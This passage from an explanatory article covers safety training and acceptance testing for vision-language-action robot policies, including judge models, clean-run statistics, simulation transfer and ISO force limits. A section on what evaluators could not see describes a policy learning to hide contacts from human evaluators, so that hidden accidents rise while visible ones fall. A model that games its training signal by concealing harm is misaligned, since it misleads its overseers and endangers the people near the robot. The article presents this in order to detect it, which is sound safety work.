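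The judge was also not very good at recognising danger. On the navigation task, it gave an image from an unsafe run a higher severity score than an image from a safe run only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This test somewhat understates the judge's ability, because many images from unsafe runs show nothing dangerous. On the wheeled robot, where the simulator recorded distances, the figure for moments before contact was 61% after a larger model proposed two extra questions. A smaller judge with two billion parameters gave the same score to every question about an image.

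The judge's prompt for the household tasks is also a problem. It begins with a statement that the simulator has detected a collision or safety violation, followed by a question about how severe it is. If the judge received this prompt with every image, the statement was usually false. If the judge received it only after a violation, the system still depended on the simulator to detect accidents. Either way, a developer who moved the method to a real kitchen would have to rewrite the prompt and check the judge again.

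ShieldVLA handled new colours and lighting better than SafeVLA. When both changed on the navigation task, SafeVLA's cost rose from 1.82 to 3.27, while ShieldVLA's fell from 1.44 to 0.77. But all the tests were in simulation, and Tayal and Nambi expect to have to recalibrate the judge and adjust the switch's threshold on real robots. They also note that the safety value can be trained to reflect danger only in places the robot visits, so a policy that almost never goes near the glass would produce a poor estimate of how close the robot can safely get.

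### Where the safety signals came from

None of these systems learned from people's judgements of which of two runs was safer, and such training seems to be rare for large VLAs. People more often check the automatic labels. For *SafeStage* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot manipulation, reviewers labelled 240 simulated runs as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's automatic evaluators caught 98.8% of the violations the reviewers marked. But the reviewers worked from video and, according to the paper, could have missed brief contacts and small clearance violations.

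The table lists what each system learned from and the result that comes closest to measuring its safety. "Cost" is the average number or severity of violations per run, so it can be compared only within a study.

| System | Source of the signal | Simulated or real | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | Models: cost functions written by GPT-4o, plus task success | Both | Collisions fell from 53% to 30% on a real robot and from 67% to 46% in simulation |
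| Action Preference Optimization | People: takeovers when the robot was failing | Both | No separate safety result in the main experiments; takeovers became rarer |
| π∗0.6 | People: success labels and corrections | Real | Task failures roughly halved on some of the hardest tasks |
| CrossVLA | No safety signal: pairs made with added noise | Simulated | Not measured |
| SafeVLA | Code: five rules in the simulator | Simulated, with a small real trial | Cost fell by 81% to 95%, depending on the task; no figures from the real trial |
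| ShieldVLA | Model judge, calibrated with one label per run | Simulated | Cost 21% to 74% lower than SafeVLA's |

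## Testing whether the trained robot is safe

Every training method described so far optimizes the policy for some signal, whether evaluators' choices, a learned cost or rules in a simulator. A policy can do well on that signal and still break glasses, so anyone deciding whether to let the robot into a kitchen needs evidence that was not used in training.

### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a policy

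For the cup task, a tester could proceed like this:

1. Before any run, write down what counts as a violation and how often it may happen, for example "the arm touches the glass" in at most 1% of runs.
2. Add instruments that the evaluators did not have, such as a force sensor under the glass and a camera behind the shelf.
3. Draw test scenes at random from the kitchens, glasses and instructions the robot is meant to handle, and keep them from the developers.
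4. Fix the number of runs in advance. Test the finished policy together with any safety filter it will use.
5. For each run, record whether the cup reached the shelf, whether there was a violation, the largest force and the smallest clearance.
6. Run a separate set of scenes designed to make the robot fail. They are not a random sample, so leave them out of the violation rate.
7. Accept the policy only if it is useful, the statistics rule out a violation rate above the limit, and no run in either set did serious harm. If the developers retrain it, start again with new scenes.

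### Measuring what evaluators could not see

A policy trained on a partial view may have learned to hide accidents (the deceptive inflation described earlier), and more video from the same camera will not reveal this. The tester can check for it by comparing the contacts that sensors record with those that evaluators notice, before and after training. Suppose the original policy touches the glass 100 times in 1,000 runs and evaluators spot 80 of the contacts. After training, the policy touches it 60 times in 1,000 runs and they spot 10. The number of contacts evaluators spot falls by 88%, but the total falls by only 40%, and hidden contacts rise from 20 to 50.

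Measuring how hard a robot would hit a person requires a special instrument. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, describes a fixed device that imitates the body part the robot might hit, using a spring and, for some parts, a layer of padding. The spring for a hand is more than seven times as stiff as the one for an abdomen. The device takes at least 1,000 readings a second because a force can peak and fade between two frames of ordinary video.

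Testers need these measurements even when a robot completes its tasks. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025), three experts graded 908 runs that had counted as successes, from three VLAs on four tasks. In some of these runs, the robot had hit objects, moved unsteadily or dropped things repeatedly before finishing. Several automatic measures of motion quality and model uncertainty correlated moderately or strongly with the experts' grades, so a tester could use them to choose which runs a person should review first.

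### Reporting success and harm together

Here are invented results for two policies, each tested 300 times:

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the shelf, no violation | 270 | 60 |
| Cup on the shelf, violation | 6 | 0 |
| Task failed, no violation | 20 | 240 |
| Task failed, violation | 4 | 0 |

Policy B had no violations, but it mostly stood still, like the driving policies that looked safe because they hardly moved. Policy A usually completed the task but had a violation in 3.3% of runs, which exceeds the 1% limit. It had a violation in 17% of its failed runs but only 2% of its successful ones, so its developers should look first at what the arm does after it misses the cup. SafeVLA examined the same kind of situation by testing on nearly impossible tasks.

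The tester should also report the worst runs individually, because an average force of 1 newton on the glass could include one run at 200 newtons. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) that one unexplained lunge or force spike may outweigh many ordinary trials. They recommend testing with blocked views, delays, ambiguous goals, disturbances and conditions outside the training data. For the cup task, the tester could hide the glass behind a cereal box, delay the camera images by a fifth of a second, nudge the glass during a run, or tell the robot to "put that up there".

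Jangir and colleagues found that all six VLAs they tested did worse when the background changed or the objects swapped places, even though these changes look harmless. The policies also did much worse in scenes built from datasets they had not trained on. These scores measured progress on the task, so they don't show how much more damage the robots would have done, but a policy that can't do its task well in a new kitchen can't be counted on to avoid hitting a glass there.

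### How many clean runs are enough

If each run has a violation with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ runs without one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean record still allows, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs, all without a violation | Highest rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
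| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At one minute per run, including resetting the scene, 300 runs take five hours and 30,000 take about three weeks of continuous work. Even a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a household robot that does 50 such tasks a day would have a violation about once every 200 days.

A good policy can fail this test by bad luck: if its true rate is 0.1%, it has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 300 runs. The tester can allow for this by planning a longer test from the start, since one violation in 473 runs supports the same 1% limit as none in about 300. But extending the test after seeing a violation gives the policy extra chances, so it will pass too often.

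Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe policy passes by chance. If a developer submits ten policies that each behave unsafely in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one gets through 300 clean runs is about 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each of the ten would need about 530 clean runs.

### A safety test as part of training

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build an acceptance test into RLHF. They split the data in two. The first part trains a model to maximise reward under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost. The second part is only for the test. The finished model answers the held-out prompts, a cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes

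$$U = \bar z + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar z$ is how far the average cost is above the limit, $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs, and $m$ is the number of answers. The factor $t$ depends on the confidence required and is about 1.3 for 90%. The algorithm returns the model only if $U$ is zero or less. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the average cost is 0.25 below the limit and the standard deviation is 1.5. With 100 answers, $U$ is −0.06 and the model passes. With 50 answers and the same average, $U$ is +0.03 and the model fails because there is too little evidence. Failing a model for lack of evidence is a sensible default for robots too, since the developer can keep the old policy.

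Chittepu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm returns an unsafe model with at most a chosen probability. They set this probability to 10% and ran 30 trials with a small language model, and no trial produced an unsafe model. By the formula for clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so the trials only just support the 10% bound. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model. In a comparison with *Safe RLHF* at five limits, with one trial each, the algorithm met all five and *Safe RLHF* missed the two strictest.

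All these experiments used text models, and the method has two weak points when applied to a robot. First, "unsafe" here means a high score from the cost model, so a policy that topples glasses will pass the test if the cost model doesn't penalize toppling them. Using measured contacts in the test would fix this.

The second is rare disasters. The formula assumes that the average cost is roughly normally distributed, which can be badly wrong for robots. Suppose one run in 1,000 costs 5,000 and the others cost nothing. The average cost is 5, well over a limit of 2. But 100 test runs have a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the test accepts the policy. Chittepu and colleagues mention another bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution as long as costs have a known maximum, but in this example it would require about seven million clean runs. Counting the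 runs that contain a serious violation, as in the procedure above, requires far fewer.

### What breaks the calculation

Both calculations assume independent runs. Suppose a tester collects 30,000 clean runs by doing 100 in each of 300 kitchens. If a kitchen's layout largely determines whether the robot's elbow hits something, the hundredth run in a kitchen adds almost no evidence, and the total is closer to 300 independent runs than to 30,000. The tester would learn more by using the same time to test in more kitchens.

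The conditions of use must also match those of the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee weakens if users start sending different prompts. A robot's conditions change when its joints wear, when the owner buys taller glasses, or when people get used to the robot and stand closer. DGUV recommends measuring contact forces again after the program changes. By that standard, the robot should be tested again after every update to its policy's weights.

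Missed violations weaken the result. If the sensors catch only half of the contacts, the true violation rate after 300 clean runs could be as high as 2%, instead of 1%. The tester can estimate the share of contacts the sensors catch by touching the glass on purpose and counting how often they respond.

### How far simulated results carry over

A simulator could produce 30,000 runs without occupying a robot for weeks, so it matters how closely simulated results match real ones. The best recent figures come from Wang and colleagues, who tested six VLAs on seven tabletop tasks, with 20 real and 200 simulated runs per task. They trained a separate version of each policy on simulated data, so the simulated runs did not test the policy that controlled the real robot. Simulated and real success rates differed by 2.1 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the overall ranking of the policies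 was the same.

The match is also closer than we would expect from 20 real runs. A policy with a true success rate of 60% would typically score about 11 points above or below that rate by chance, yet none of the 42 comparisons differed by more than 7 points. Somebody should repeat the experiment before developers rely on its precision.

Even if the figures hold, they measure success rates rather than violation rates. An error of two percentage points hardly matters when one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 5%, but it is about 200 times a violation rate of 1 in 10,000. Jangir and colleagues compared simulation with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, where the same two policies succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both. They caution that simulators still struggle with fine contact, such as plugging in a charger. Whether a glass slides, tips or cracks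 also depends on contact.

There is less evidence about harm, and it is less reassuring. In the GRAPE experiments, the version trained for speed collided less often than the original model in simulation but more often on the real robot. Differences between the tasks or chance may explain part of this, but a developer who looked only at the simulation results would have concluded that training for speed made the robot safer.

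Simulation is therefore most useful for finding failures. A tester can search thousands of simulated kitchens for scenes where the elbow hits something, then stage those scenes with a real arm and a plastic glass. Any claim that violations are rare should be based on real runs, at least until someone has compared violations in simulation with those measured on the real robot, using the same policy in the same scenes.

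### Written limits and learned preferences

Researchers have already measured safe limits for some hazards, so these don't need to be inferred from people's choices. A new edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare it with the 2011 edition in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. If a robot works next to people and relies on limited force to keep them safe, the company that installs it must now measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts. The new edition also includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that set contact limits for each part of the body, but the limits are now in an advisory annex.

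DGUV's guidance lists values that went into the 2016 specification:

| Body part | Clamping force | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hand or finger | 140 N | 280 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N |

The separate limits on pressure come from a study of 100 people. Each limit is the third quartile of their pain thresholds, so about three quarters of them had begun to feel pain at that pressure. Somebody still had to decide how much pain is acceptable, but they did so once, publicly, and using measurements.

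Evaluators who compare video clips would have to rediscover such a number without seeing force. They might also accept a harder squeeze in exchange for a faster robot. Writing the limit down avoids both problems. Pagliarani and colleagues define a margin

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{F}{F_{\max}},$$

where $F$ is the contact force and $F_{\max}$ is the limit. Clamping a hand with 100 newtons gives a margin of 0.29, and 160 newtons gives −0.14, which is a violation. A developer can use this margin in training, and the tester can check it with a force sensor.

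A controller can also enforce a force limit whatever the policy outputs. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a method for teaching robots assembly tasks, puts a fixed layer between the policy and the motors. This layer allows large forces while the arm moves freely and lowers the limit when the arm touches something.

The new edition of ISO 10218 goes further for Class I, its gentlest category, by requiring the hardware to meet safety limits without help from software. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists these limits: the robot's moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, its tool moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and it can exert at most 50 newtons. Even a badly trained policy could then not press harder than 50 newtons, although that is enough force to break a wine glass.

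Under DGUV's guidance, a tester who measures contact forces must ignore any limit on force or speed that is not a designated safety function. A policy's learned habit of slowing down near people would presumably not count, so the tester would have to assume the highest speed and force that the safety controller allows. This is strict but reasonable while nobody can guarantee what a large model will do in a new scene.

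These rules do not yet cover robots in home kitchens. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and any place open to people other than working adults. A separate ISO draft, 21260, sets contact thresholds for a wider range of machines, including care and domestic robots.

### Hazards without a simple threshold

A defender of learned preferences can reply that the hardest cases have no numeric limit. For example, the force limits don't help when a robot carries a knife across a kitchen while a child plays on the floor, because they assume blunt contact. Ten newtons on a hundredth of a square centimetre of blade is a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, above every limit in DGUV's list. Pagliarani and colleagues restrict their formula to blunt impact and sustained contact, and call for additional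 criteria for sharp tools and heat. They also stress that limits depend on the person, with a premature infant as the extreme case.

A minimum-distance rule is easy to write but captures little of what a parent would object to. A blade one metre from a toddler seems acceptable if it points down and is moving away, but not if it is at the toddler's height and moving towards them when they have just stood up. People can recognise the difference on sight, but no one is likely to list every combination of angle, speed and attention in advance.

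This is a good argument for using human judgement, though not for relying on it alone. The developer can still write down minimum requirements, for example that the blade never comes within half a metre of a child and that the robot stops if it loses track of the child. The developer can then use human preferences to choose among the movements that meet them.

A tester can check how the robot handles a knife near a child by using a rubber knife and a moving, child-sized dummy, which allows 300 runs without putting anyone at risk. A panel of people who supplied none of the training labels then watches footage from every camera and marks each run as acceptable or not. If they accept all 300, the rate of unacceptable runs is probably below 1%, provided the dummy moves enough like a child and the panel notices what a parent in the room would.
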